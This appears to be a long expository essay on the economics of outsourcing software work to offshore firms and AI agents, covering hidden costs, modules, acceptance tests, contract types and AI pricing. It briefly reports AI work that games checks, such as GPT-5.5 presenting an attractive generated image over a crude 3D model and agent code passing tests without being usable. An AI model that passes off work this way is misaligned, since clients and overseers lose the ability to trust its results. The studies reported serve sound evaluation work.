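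A hypothetical budget for the water company shows how a large wage saving can shrink. Six staff programmers could write the billing program in a year at $120,000 each, or $720,000 in total. An offshore firm offers to do it for $288,000, which is 60% less. The other items cover only the extra effort that outsourcing would require of the company, with a month of staff time valued at $10,000.

| Item | Cost |
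|---|---|
| Offshore firm's bill | $288,000 |
| Writing a more detailed specification (6 months of staff time) | $60,000 |
| Teaching the offshore team the tariffs and the old system (4 months) | $40,000 |
| Travel | $30,000 |
| Coordinating the two teams (6 months) | $60,000 |
| Checking designs and testing the program (8 months) | $80,000 |
| Correcting faulty work (5 months) | $50,000 |
| Teaching replacements for programmers who leave (2 months) | $20,000 |
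| **Total** | **$628,000** |

The extra costs come to $340,000, which reduces the saving from $432,000 (60%) to $92,000 (about 13%). If the extra costs were 27% higher, the company would save nothing. On a job that required less knowledge of the company, such as a website showing current tariffs, the extra costs might be half as large. The company would then save 36%.

If the company had anticipated every item in the budget except the correction of faulty work, it would have expected to save about 20% and missed that target by 7 points, roughly the average shortfall in the survey by Larsen and colleagues. A firm's extra costs can therefore be much larger than its shortfall, as long as it expected most of them.

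### What changes when an AI agent does the work

None of these researchers considered AI agents, so applying their cost items to agents is inference. Some items disappear, such as trips to India to help test programs and the loss of workers to better jobs. The company also saves the effort that one of the bank's managers spent reading CVs and persuading good people to stay on his project. Time zones do not matter either, although they added no measurable cost at the bank.

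A company may face another form of turnover when the provider replaces the model behind its AI agent. The new model can read the same instructions, so the company does not have to teach it from scratch. But the new model may interpret them differently, and the company has to repeat its tests to find out.

Knowledge transfer changes more when the work goes to an AI agent. A contractor's programmer who learns the tariffs in March still knows them in April, but an agent typically starts each session without the information from the last one unless someone has stored it and supplies it again. If an employee spends 20 minutes explaining the billing rules at the start of each session, 500 sessions take up about 167 hours. If she instead spends 40 hours writing the rules down, every later session can start from that document with almost no extra work, though somebody has to keep it up to date.

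This works only for knowledge that people can write down. The manager of the old payment platform at the German bank estimated that 60% of the relevant knowledge was on paper and the rest was in people's heads. An AI agent can read the written part much faster than a new programmer. To learn the rest, a programmer could sit next to an experienced colleague for a month, but an AI agent needs someone to realise that a rule exists and tell the agent about it. The cost of specifying the work therefore remains, and it may rise for companies that used to rely on contractors to pick things up along the way.

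Misunderstandings remain too. At the bank, one contractor's team worked for a long time on a document that went in completely the wrong direction. The bank then asked to see partial results earlier. An AI agent can also misread an instruction and continue, but it may waste an hour where the team wasted weeks, so starting again loses little time once somebody notices. On the current-account project, the bank discovered misunderstandings by asking the contractor's staff to explain what they had learned. The water company can ask an AI agent to do that, but a good summary of the discount rules would be weaker evidence of understanding than it is from a person, because an AI agent may summarise a rule well and still apply it wrongly.

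Coordination costs depend on how many AI agents the company uses. One agent working on one change needs little coordination. If six agents each make a change to the billing program at the same time, any of the fifteen pairs of changes may conflict, and someone has to make sure, for example, that the new pensioner discount still works with the new rule for mid-month moves. *Hidden Costs and the Role of Modularity* (2013), a follow-up study on offshoring, found that hidden costs hurt performance less when the work was modular, because modular work needs less coordination. The same should hold for AI agents whose tasks do not overlap.

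The cost of checking is the most likely to grow, because an AI agent can produce so much work. The price of programmers used to limit how much code a company ordered, and so how much it had to review. If each change to a program takes an hour to review, fifty changes a week would take a reviewer more than a full working week, even if the agent makes them for almost nothing. The company then has to hire more reviewers, let the changes wait, or review them less carefully.

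A higher total cost of checking can be justified. If each of the fifty changes is worth more than the hour it takes to check, the company is better off making all of them. But when changes are cheap, people may request ones that nobody would have requested at the old price, and checking these takes the reviewer's time away from important ones.

Suppose the AI agent costs $20,000 where the offshore firm charged $288,000. The company saves $50,000 because it no longer pays for travel or for training replacements, but it spends twice as much on checking, which adds $80,000. The total is $390,000, 46% less than the company would spend doing the work itself. Its extra costs would have to rise by a further 89% to eliminate the saving.

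On these assumptions the AI agent is clearly the better choice, but the company's own staff time is now 95% of the cost, up from about half with the offshore firm. The saving therefore depends on how much time staff spend, which doesn't appear on any invoice and which the German bank didn't track properly.

### Measuring the time that developers save

Experiments that time people at work can partly make up for such missing records. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in a trial it ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, most of which took an hour or two, from projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 40%.

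Random assignment helps here because developers who choose when to use AI may use it mainly on easy tasks. The projects also resembled the hardest cases at the German bank, because the developers already knew a great deal that the AI tools would have needed to learn. One project, for example, recreated much of a web browser in JavaScript. We would expect a slowdown if explaining such tasks and repairing the results took longer than writing the code. The 20% slowdown is consistent with developers spending a lot of time on checking, but it doesn't measure that time separately, because it covers everything a task involved, including instructing the AI and waiting for it.

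The result is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but concluded that the data were unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some participants also left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. Both kinds of selection make AI look less useful than it is. METR believes the newer models speed developers up materially, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

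METR also noted that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. Suppose a programmer needs two hours to do a task alone. With an AI agent, the task takes three hours, but she spends only 40 minutes of that giving instructions and reviewing the result. If she runs four agents in parallel, she finishes four tasks in three hours, instead of the one and a half she would finish alone. Judged by the time each task takes, she looks 50% slower, even though she gets more than twice as much done.

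Her gain depends on those 40 minutes. If the work needs more careful review and takes her 90 minutes per task, she can complete only two tasks in three hours, however many agents she runs. At two hours per task, she gains nothing, and the company still has to pay for the agents.

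## Specifications, modules and acceptance tests

Review time limits how many AI agents one programmer can run. Software buyers faced a similar limit long before AI agents, since few could read the code they paid for. They dealt with it by finding ways to check software without reading its code. The buyer writes a specification of what the program must do and divides the program into modules that a contractor can deliver separately. Buyer and contractor also agree in advance on acceptance tests, which determine whether the buyer must pay for a delivery.

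### Where work can change hands

Other parts of a program use a module only through a fixed interface, which lists what goes in and what comes out. The water company might have one module that calculates a household's charge and another that prints the bill. The programmer of the printing module needs to know that an amount arrives in cents, but not how the other module calculates it. The computer scientist David Parnas described this principle, information hiding, in 1972, and advised programmers to put each decision that is likely to change in its own module. If all the tariff rules are in one module, the company can change the tariff without changing the printing module.

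Information hiding also affects who can buy what from whom. *Where do transactions come from?* (Baldwin, 2007) describes production as a network of tasks linked by transfers of material, energy and information. To turn a transfer into a sale, buyer and seller have to define what changes hands, count or measure it, and arrange payment. Baldwin calls the costs of this work mundane transaction costs, to distinguish them from the losses through opportunism that concerned Williamson. Mundane transaction costs are lowest at a thin crossing point, where only a few simple things pass from one group of tasks to another.

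Her example is a medieval smithy and a kitchen, with five workers each. Within each, all the workers pass material or information to one another, but the only thing that passes between the two is a finished pot hook. The smith and the cook both know what a pot hook is and can count them, and the cook knows what one is worth to her. If she bought the iron half-forged, they would need a way to describe and value it, and she would have to learn something about forging.

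Barzel predicted that firms would trade at the points in a work process where output is easy to measure. Baldwin explains why output is easier to measure at some points than at others, and her account implies that people can create more of these points by redesigning the work.

There is no thin crossing point between the design of a laptop and the design of its disk drive. Each design depends on the other, so the engineers have to exchange questions and proposals constantly. A contract that pays only for finished drives gives the drive maker little reason to answer the laptop engineers. A contract that priced every answer would create a lot of paperwork and reward pointless answers. Baldwin recommends an arrangement between these two, preferably within a long relationship, and a single firm if that fails.

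A car manufacturer found another solution in 1994, when it wanted a new plastic for car interiors. It listed eight requirements, including heat resistance, strength and cost, and gave each one a test procedure and a standard. The plastics company would be paid only if its material passed. The two companies could then do most of their design work separately. But the car manufacturer also wanted a "rich, lustrous appearance", which its designers could not define, measure or test. The companies worked on this by sending samples back and forth, and they relied on their relationship instead of adding the work to the contract.

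Modules can also protect a buyer from the hold-up problem that Williamson described. Baldwin reports that a software company had spread another firm's licensed components throughout its product. Before the licence expired, the company's engineers moved them all into one module that the rest of the product did not depend on, so the company could replace them if the licensor raised the price. The water company could likewise isolate code that depends on one provider's AI agent.

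Baldwin's article offers a theory with examples, and the evidence she cites is mixed. Hoetker's 2006 study of notebook computers found that firms changed suppliers more often for modular products but did not outsource those products more. A clean interface may make a supplier easier to replace without being a sufficient reason to outsource.

### One module from order to payment

Suppose the water company orders the module that splits a bill when a tenant moves out mid-month. The module receives an account number and a moving date, looks up the meter readings, and returns what each tenant owes, in cents. The bill is a standing charge of $15 a month, which the tenants split by days, plus $2 per cubic metre. In a 30-day month, a tenant who leaves after 10 days and 8 cubic metres owes $5 + $16 = $21. The next tenant, who uses 12 cubic metres, owes $10 + $24 = $34.

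The company and the offshore firm agree on two acceptance tests. For 200 past moves, the module must produce the same amounts as the old system. The two amounts must also add up to what a single tenant would have paid for the whole month, which is $55 here. The tests are contractible measures because an outside expert could rerun them in a dispute. The contract also states how long the company has to test a delivery and how many repairs the firm may attempt before the company can cancel.

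The first delivery fails six of the 200 test cases, all of them moves in February 2024. The module counts 28 days in every February, so in a leap year one tenant pays 10/28 of the standing charge and the next pays 19/28. Together they pay $15.54 instead of $15. The company rejects the delivery and sends back the six cases without having to find the faulty line of code. The firm repairs the module at its own expense. The company then reruns all 200 cases, because a repair can break something that worked before, and pays once they all pass.

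The module may still have serious faults. It might paste the account number straight into a database command, so someone who types a command instead of a number could read other households' records. The tests do not reveal this flaw because they use only genuine account numbers.

The code may also be hard to maintain. If the firm copied the rule for sharing the standing charge into nine places, today's bills will still be correct, but when the rule changes, a programmer has to find all nine copies, and any she misses will produce wrong bills.

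A case may also arise that nobody foresaw. None of the 200 past moves involved a new meter, but suppose the company replaces a meter in the same month as a move. The old meter showed 8,412 on moving day, and the new one, which started at zero, shows 9 at the end of the month. The module calculates that the new tenant used minus 8,403 cubic metres and credits her with about $16,800.

A rule that no bill may be negative would have stopped that credit, even if nobody had thought of replacement meters. General rules can be more useful than a longer list of examples. The company can also test for the security hole once someone has thought of the attack. The nine copies are harder to test for because the module's output is correct. A programmer probably has to read the code to find them.

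If an AI agent writes the module, the agent loses nothing when it is rejected, and the company usually pays the provider for the attempt either way. The tests still determine what the company uses, but they no longer give the author a reason to be careful. The company also accepts hidden faults more often if it can try again after a rejection. Suppose half of the agent's modules are sound, 40% fail the tests, and 10% pass with a hidden fault. If the company reruns the agent until a module passes, one accepted module in six has a hidden fault, even if the agent doesn't try to game the tests.

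### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined whether experienced developers would accept code that passes tests. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests, which the agent had not seen, in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 pieces of the agent's work by hand and found none ready to use. Four had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one did not perform its main function correctly. METR roughly estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of repair on average, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task. The agent's work therefore had some value, but a buyer would still have to find and repair the faults.

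A larger comparison followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming tasks with automatic tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Most of the changes had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have refused roughly half of those, even after METR allowed for differences of opinion among reviewers.

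That allowance matters because maintainers also reject good human work. When they reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved 68%. METR therefore counts a model with a 34% approval rate as reaching 50% of the human level. On this adjusted scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests.

Some of the rejected changes only broke a project's style rules. Others damaged unrelated code or did not solve the problem. METR did not have a separate category for security, so the study can't show how often tests miss faults like the one in the billing module.

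The AI models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. The study is good evidence that passing the tests was a poor substitute for reviewing those models' code, but it is not evidence that AI agents cannot write acceptable code.

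### Smaller parts or longer chains

If an AI agent's work is hard to check, the company can try dividing it further. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a rule called "contract-first decomposition". The delegator should hand over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator should split the task again until each part suits an available check, such as an automatic test or a formal proof. The rule is meant for AI agents that delegate to other agents as well as for people.

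The water company could apply the rule to its billing program, but checking each module does not fully check the program. Suppose one module takes $10 off a pensioner's monthly bill and another splits the bill when someone moves. Both modules pass their tests, but when one pensioner moves out and another moves in, each gets $10 off, so the company grants $20 for one home in one month. Somebody has to decide what should happen in that case and test the two modules together. Dividing the program into modules also does little for qualities of the whole program, such as how easy it is to change.

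A model by Demirer, Horton, Immorlica, Lucier and Shahidi (2026) gives a reason to group steps together instead of checking each one. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) summarises the model, in which production consists of steps in a fixed order and a firm can give several neighbouring steps to AI as one chain. A person checks only the output of the last step, so longer chains mean fewer checks. If a step that only a person can do falls in the middle, the chain breaks and each piece needs its own check.

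Whether to check every step or only the final result depends on how reliable each step is and how much the final check costs. Suppose a task has three steps, each costing $5 to do and $60 to check (these figures are invented and do not come from the model). Suppose also that checks find every error and that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. If each step succeeds with probability p, checking every step costs 3 × $65 / p on average. Checking only the final result costs ($15 + final check) / p³ on average, because an error in any step means redoing all three.

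| Success rate of each step | Check every step | Chain with a $60 final check | Chain with a $150 final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $205 | $87 | $192 |
| 80% | $244 | $146 | $322 |
| 60% | $325 | $347 | $764 |

With a $60 final check, the chain is cheaper if each step succeeds more than about 62% of the time, and with a $150 check that threshold rises to about 92%. A small improvement in the AI agent can therefore change how the company organises the work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a similar effect in the model, where better AI may change little until it passes a threshold, at which point firms rearrange whole jobs.

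The final check takes little effort only if errors from earlier steps show up in the final output. A clerk who inspects only the bills can catch a wrong tariff, but she will miss a security hole however long she spends, because it does not show up in the bills.

The two proposals can be reconciled. The company can let an AI agent work through several steps unchecked, as long as the chain ends at a point where someone can judge the result thoroughly and with little effort. For work done by people, Baldwin similarly recommended keeping tasks that depend closely on each other in a "transaction-free zone" and placing sales at its edges.

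### Work that needs a human judge

Much paid work has no automatic test. The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do freelance projects such as architectural drawings, product designs and animated advertisements. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average. Human evaluators compare the AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

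When the index came out in 2025, the best AI agent reached 2.5%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Newer models have come out since, so the best current rate is probably higher.

Even a sixfold improvement may not make it worthwhile to delegate every project. A client who always tried Fable 5 first would avoid the freelancer's fee in 15.8% of cases. If those projects cost as much as the others, that saves about $95 per project on average, so the attempt and the check must cost less than that in total. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, though it did not always need that much. A client who could tell in advance which projects suited the AI agent would do much better.

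The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted the judge until it matched human decisions on earlier models. But it then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so well over half of the work it accepted was below their standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the model in the right software to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at using such software.

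The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company choose between AI agents, but it would be a poor acceptance test for a single delivery. The researchers also had a second AI agent review each draft and send it back for revision, which improved the work that the human evaluators saw.

Clients had already written a brief for each of these projects, so the index leaves out much of the cost of specifying work. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can take over whole professions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since tested AI agents on tasks that its own staff do regularly, and the agents had to gather context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models earned 65% of the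 available marks on average. But work can earn partial marks and still have a fault that makes it unusable. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### Does a complete specification cost as much as the work?

A sceptic could object that this only moves the work from writing the program to specifying it. To check a program fully, the water company would have to write down what should happen in every case, and a document that precise would almost be the program itself. Baldwin's account partly supports the objection. She notes that contracts for chemical plants can run to hundreds of pages, and that a buyer can separate two designs only by knowing in detail how they depend on each other. Tomašev and colleagues likewise accept that for short, simple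 and unimportant tasks, the overhead of formal delegation can exceed the value of the task.

But a check can be much shorter than the work. The rule that two tenants' bills must add up to the bill for the whole month takes one sentence, and it exposed the leap-year error without describing how to calculate either bill. The old system's 200 bills were another check that nobody had to write. The company can also reuse a specification when it orders a new version. And a staff programmer would also have to find out who counts as a pensioner, so the extra work in delegating is writing the answer down and testing it.

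The objection is stronger where no short rule or old system exists. Suppose a staff programmer could write a new module in 20 hours. Writing a specification and tests for an AI agent takes her 14 hours, and reviewing the result takes 4. Delegation then saves only 2 hours.

An AI agent can also draft the specification and the tests. If she needs 6 hours to check and correct the drafts, the total falls to 10 hours and delegation saves half her time. If she skims them in an hour, delegation appears to save 15 hours, but she may miss the specification gap, the difference between what the company wrote and what it wants. For example, the draft might grant the discount to everyone aged 65 or over, while the company means anyone who draws a state pension. If the agent writes both the program and the tests from that draft, every test will pass even though a 62-year-old pensioner will pay the full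 price.

Drafted tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests can reject other correct solutions. An AI agent that writes tests to fit its own program could cause the same problem, and the company would then pay to repair a module that already worked.

The company can reduce both risks by taking the expected answers from somewhere other than the AI agent, such as the old system or bills the clerk works out by hand. People often find a concrete case easier to judge than a general rule. The clerk might miss the mistake in "aged 65 or over", but she will probably notice it if she sees a full-price bill for a 62-year-old on a state pension. The AI agent can help find such cases by listing households whose bills would differ under two readings of the rule, so that the clerk only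 has to decide which bill is right.

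## Paying for results or paying for process

Acceptance tests apply only if the water company is buying finished modules. The company could instead pay the offshore programmers by the hour and supervise how they work. Under an output contract, the client pays for a delivered result, for example through a fixed price or a piece rate. Under a process contract, the client pays for time, other inputs or an agreed procedure, and usually does some monitoring. The usual process contract in software is "time and materials", under which the client pays an agreed hourly rate.

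### Who bears the cost of overruns and faults

*The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance* (Gopal and Koka, 2009) explains that a fixed price puts the risk of overruns on the contractor, while an hourly rate puts it on the client. Suppose an offshore contractor expects a module to take 400 hours, each costing it $40. It offers to do the work for a fixed $22,000 or for $50 an hour.

| | Fixed price | Hourly rate |
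|---|---|---|
| Company pays if the work takes 400 hours | $22,000 | $20,000 |
| Firm's profit | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Company pays if the work takes 600 hours | $22,000 | $30,000 |
| Firm's profit | –$2,000 | $6,000 |

The fixed price is $2,000 higher than the expected hourly bill because the firm wants compensation for the risk. With an hourly rate, an overrun increases the firm's profit, so the company has to watch for slow work. With a fixed price, the firm keeps $40 for every hour it saves, whether by working efficiently or by skipping a test.

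The two contracts also divide the cost of poor quality differently. Under a fixed price, the firm pays to repair whatever fails the acceptance tests, and the company bears the cost of faults the tests miss. Under an hourly rate, the company normally pays for the repairs as well. The firm then has less reason to rush, but also less reason to get the module right the first time.

### Which measure to pay for

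Barzel's theory suggests paying for whatever is easier to measure. If a water company hires someone to read meters, it can count his readings more easily than it can monitor how long he works. If it hires someone to handle difficult complaints, it can track her hours more easily than it can judge whether she treated each household fairly. The measure also has to reflect something the company wants. Lines of code are easy to count, but a program with more lines may well be worse.

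The management scholar William Ouchi argued in 1979 that the choice also depends on whether the organisation understands the work well enough to prescribe how to do it. An engineer who knows how to flush a water main can check that a crew follows the right steps, even though she can't see inside the pipe. Nobody can write reliable steps for winning back an angry customer, but the company can count how many customers withdraw their complaints. Ouchi thought an organisation that can neither measure the result nor prescribe the steps would have to rely on people who share its aims. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is probably training by the provider. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen similarly argue that people who don't intend to review an agent's code line by line need an agent already aligned with their goals.

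The company can base payment on more than one measure. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that payment should depend on every signal that adds information about the contractor's effort to what the other measures reveal. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

For example, suppose careful testing costs the offshore firm an extra $3,000, and the company can't observe whether the firm did it. The module passes its acceptance test 90% of the time if the firm was careful and 60% of the time if it was careless. The company can also inspect the firm's test log, which is complete 80% of the time if the firm was careful and 20% of the time if it wasn't. If the two signals are otherwise independent, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

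| Outcome | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, complete log | 72% | 12% |
| Pass, incomplete log | 18% | 48% |
| Fail, complete log | 8% | 8% |
| Fail, incomplete log | 2% | 32% |

A careless firm is four times as likely as a careful one to deliver a module that fails. But both firms are equally likely to deliver a failed module with a complete log, so that combination isn't evidence of carelessness. The careless firm is more likely to deliver a module that passes but has an incomplete log.

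Suppose the company can pay a bonus for good results but can't impose a fine for bad ones. If it pays the bonus for any pass, being careful raises the firm's chance of earning it by 30 percentage points. The bonus must then be $10,000 to justify the firm's spending $3,000 on testing, and the company pays $9,000 on average. If the bonus also requires a complete log, being careful raises the chance by 60 points. A bonus of $5,000 is now enough, and the average cost falls to $3,600. The company should therefore be willing to spend up to $5,400 per module to obtain and read the log.

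The saving in this example arises because the company cannot impose fines. Holmström's original argument was about risk. A contractor who dislikes risk wants extra pay for accepting an uncertain reward, and better signals make the reward depend less on luck. The same reasoning applies to events outside the contractor's control. If the company's own test server was down for a week, a late delivery is weaker evidence against the contractor, and the contract should allow for the outage.

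Either way, the signal must stay informative once money depends on it. If a careless firm learns to produce a complete log 80% of the time, the log no longer distinguishes it from a careful one, and the average cost of the bonus goes back to $9,000.

### What Indian software contracts show

A client who pays by the hour has to trust the contractor, so contractors with good reputations should get hourly contracts more easily. Banerjee and Duflo examined this in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* (2000), using data on 230 projects by 125 Indian customised-software firms.

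*Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* (Olken, 2008) summarises an argument about how reputation affects software contracts. Nobody knows how difficult a software project is until work begins, and if it overruns, each side can blame the other. A fixed price makes the contractor responsible for overruns, but it also gives the client an incentive to misbehave, for instance by adding requests and insisting that they were part of the original order. Contractors therefore prefer to charge for time and materials, but clients agree only if the contractor has a good reputation. The argument predicts more time-and-materials contracts for older firms, for repeat clients and for projects done for a parent company.

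Banerjee and Duflo concluded that reputation mattered. The original contracts varied with firm characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation, and so did the outcomes after renegotiation. The second result shows that the original contract doesn't fully determine who pays for an overrun. In the earlier example, 200 extra hours cost the offshore firm $8,000 under a fixed price. The water company might agree to pay half of that if its own late changes caused some of the delay, and a firm with a good reputation may get such an agreement more easily.

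However, the study didn't observe reputation directly. Older firms may also be better at estimating how long work will take, which would make hourly billing less risky for the client. According to Olken, the analysis controlled for characteristics of the project and the client, but only those the survey recorded.

The choice of contract also depends on the project. Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2003), in *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, studied 93 projects by one leading Indian contractor. According to a later erratum, 55 had fixed-price contracts and 38 had time-and-materials contracts. Team size, resource shortages and uncertain requirements all helped explain which contract the parties chose. If the water company hasn't decided which discounts to offer, for example, a contractor that quotes a fixed price has to guess how much work it is promising, and the company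 has to pay for that risk or argue over every change.

Parties can also combine the two contracts. Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss (2013), in *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services*, argue that very changeable specifications lead to many variations on fixed-price and time-and-materials contracts. One possible variation is an hourly rate with a cap. If the water company pays $50 an hour up to $26,000, a 400-hour module still costs it $20,000, and a 600-hour module costs $4,000 less than it would without the cap. The firm still makes a $2,000 profit on the longer job but loses $40 on each further hour.

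Paying for process works well only if the client can check the process. *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing* uses a mathematical model to show that a fixed price often suits simple projects with a short development time, while time and materials works well for more complex projects if the client can audit them efficiently and effectively. This condition matters because complex work is often hard to audit.

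Some freelance platforms make auditing easier by recording hourly work sessions. Liang, Hong and Gu found that such records partly replaced reputation when clients chose whom to hire. The informativeness principle would suggest this, since a client who can observe the work needs to infer less from a freelancer's past.

### Quality under each contract

Gopal and Koka argued in *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010) that a fixed price should lead to better software than an hourly rate, even though the contractor could profit from cutting corners. A contractor that bears the cost of overruns has good reason to work efficiently and to assign better-trained people to the project, which should also improve quality. Better quality should raise the contractor's profit margin only under a fixed price, because under an hourly rate the client pays for any extra work.

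They tested these ideas on 100 projects by a leading Indian contractor and found strong support for their main thesis, that the causes of quality and the financial return to it differ between the two contracts. Fixed prices therefore don't necessarily lead to careless work. But this reasoning depends on faults being found while the contractor still has to repair them. A fixed price gives the contractor little reason to prevent a security hole that nobody will find until three years after the last payment.

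Contractors don't necessarily earn more from the contract that rewards quality. *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* cites earlier research in which offshore contractors earned higher average profits from time and materials contracts than from fixed-price ones. We can't tell from these averages which contract would be more profitable for a particular project, because contractors may use fixed prices mainly for a different kind of work.

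Informal cooperation can fill some of the gaps in either type of contract. Gopal and Koka's 2009 paper studied relational governance, the parts of a business relationship that the contract leaves out, such as trust, flexibility and mutual favours. In 105 projects by one Indian contractor, relational governance raised the contractor's profit only under fixed prices and raised quality only under time and materials. In both cases the benefit went to the party that bore more risk. The pattern may not hold for other contractors.

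For work delegated to AI, this kind of cooperation would have to come from the provider. A large customer may have a contact there who will adjust the terms when something unexpected happens, but a small customer that accepts standard terms online probably does not.

### Paying AI providers by token, subscription or outcome

Most AI providers charge by the token or sell subscriptions. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and customers who pay by the token are charged for the text the model reads and writes. Paying by the token resembles a time-and-materials contract, with computation in place of hours. If the water company pays $10 per million tokens and an AI agent needs 500,000 tokens to add a discount to the billing program, the change costs $5. If the agent tries several approaches that fail and uses five million tokens, the company pays $50, even if the result is useless.

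Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that per-token pricing can reward wordiness. Competition should limit this, since customers can compare the cost of a whole task as well as the price of a token, but comparing takes effort and they may not do it often. Customers also find it hard to predict the bill. Colleagues told the two researchers about spending research budgets alarmingly fast, and about one student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget.

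Many providers offer usage limits, which work somewhat like the cap on an hourly contract. But a contractor who reaches the cap usually still has to finish the job, whereas an AI agent that reaches a usage limit may stop with the program unfinished, and the customer still pays for the tokens used.

Dividing a project's budget better among its stages can reduce waste, but the customer still bears the risk that the work will fail. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report an experiment in which an AI system estimated how much quality each stage would gain from more money, and an ordinary algorithm then divided the budget. The results were closer in quality to a run with no budget limit than when the AI system divided the money itself. The advantage was larger for harder projects and tighter budgets.

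Subscriptions reverse the provider's incentive. Once a customer has paid for the month, every additional token costs the provider money, so the provider gains by using less computation as long as the customer doesn't leave. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen connect this with a recent decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to medium.

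The changes were meant to save tokens and shorten waiting times, which many users may have wanted, so the episode is weak evidence that Anthropic deliberately lowered quality to increase profits. It does show that a provider can change how much effort goes into a task while the price stays the same. This point is about the provider's incentives and does not depend on Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's further claim that AI agents themselves act as if they were maximising money.

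Outcome pricing, which several prominent AI providers promote, is an output contract. Amazon's 2026 guidance for companies using AI agents recommends tying payments to measurable business results. In one suggested arrangement, a company that delegates recruitment pays one amount for each candidate successfully screened and another for each successful hire. The provider then bears the cost of failed attempts and has to recover it through the price of successful ones. If each attempt costs $5 and 80% succeed, the provider must charge at least $6.25 per success. If only 20% succeed, it must charge at least $25.

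The parties also have to agree on what counts as success. Suppose the water company uses an AI agent to answer questions about bills and pays the provider $1 for each resolved case. Out of 1,000 customers, 600 confirm that the agent answered their question, 150 ask for a person, and 250 stop replying. The company owes $600 if only confirmed cases count and $850 if silence also counts. Some of the silent customers got what they needed, while others gave up. Excluding anyone who contacts the company again within a week would be fairer. If 100 of the silent customers do so, the bill is $750. But this rule still counts people who gave up for good, and the provider could dispute cases in which a customer called back about something else.

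Outcome pricing may not become widespread. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect payment for computation to remain common if providers compete mainly on performance. If a few providers dominate, perhaps only customers with enough bargaining power could negotiate payment for results. Outcome pricing could also spread simply because customers like it.

### Inspecting only some of the answers

Another reason to pay for results is that customers often can't verify what they are buying. A provider could charge for its best model and secretly answer with a cheaper one. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, describe this as moral hazard on the provider's side and cite research that found the substitution hard to detect from the answers alone. They propose a contract that makes using the better model more profitable for the provider.

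The main difficulty is the cost of inspection. In an example from the paper, the better model costs the provider $1 more than the cheap one and produces an answer worth $2 to the customer, while the cheap model's answer is worth nothing. The customer has to pay the provider $1 and spend another $1 on an inspection to find out which model the provider used, so it gains nothing from the better answer.

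The customer can reduce the cost of inspection by inspecting at random. It could inspect one answer in ten and pay $10 whenever an inspection confirms the better model. The provider still receives $1 per answer on average, but the average cost of inspection falls to 10 cents. With one inspection in a hundred and a payment of $100, it falls to 1 cent. Saig and colleagues show that there is no best contract of this kind, because the customer can always save more by inspecting less often and paying more. But few providers would want to be paid this way. The customer also has a strong reason not to inspect once the work is delivered, since an inspection costs $1 and obliges it to pay another $100.

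The paper therefore considers more realistic restrictions. One is that an inspection may reduce the payment but never increase it, as when a closer look at a program reveals faults. In the simple example, this restriction removes the entire saving from random inspection, but in other cases random inspection still helps.

Another approach is to use a cheap signal to decide which answers to inspect. Saig and colleagues tested this with 805 prompts and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The expensive inspection compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers assumed that an answer that won this comparison was worth $2 to the customer, and they looked for the contract that would give the customer the most value after payments and inspection costs.

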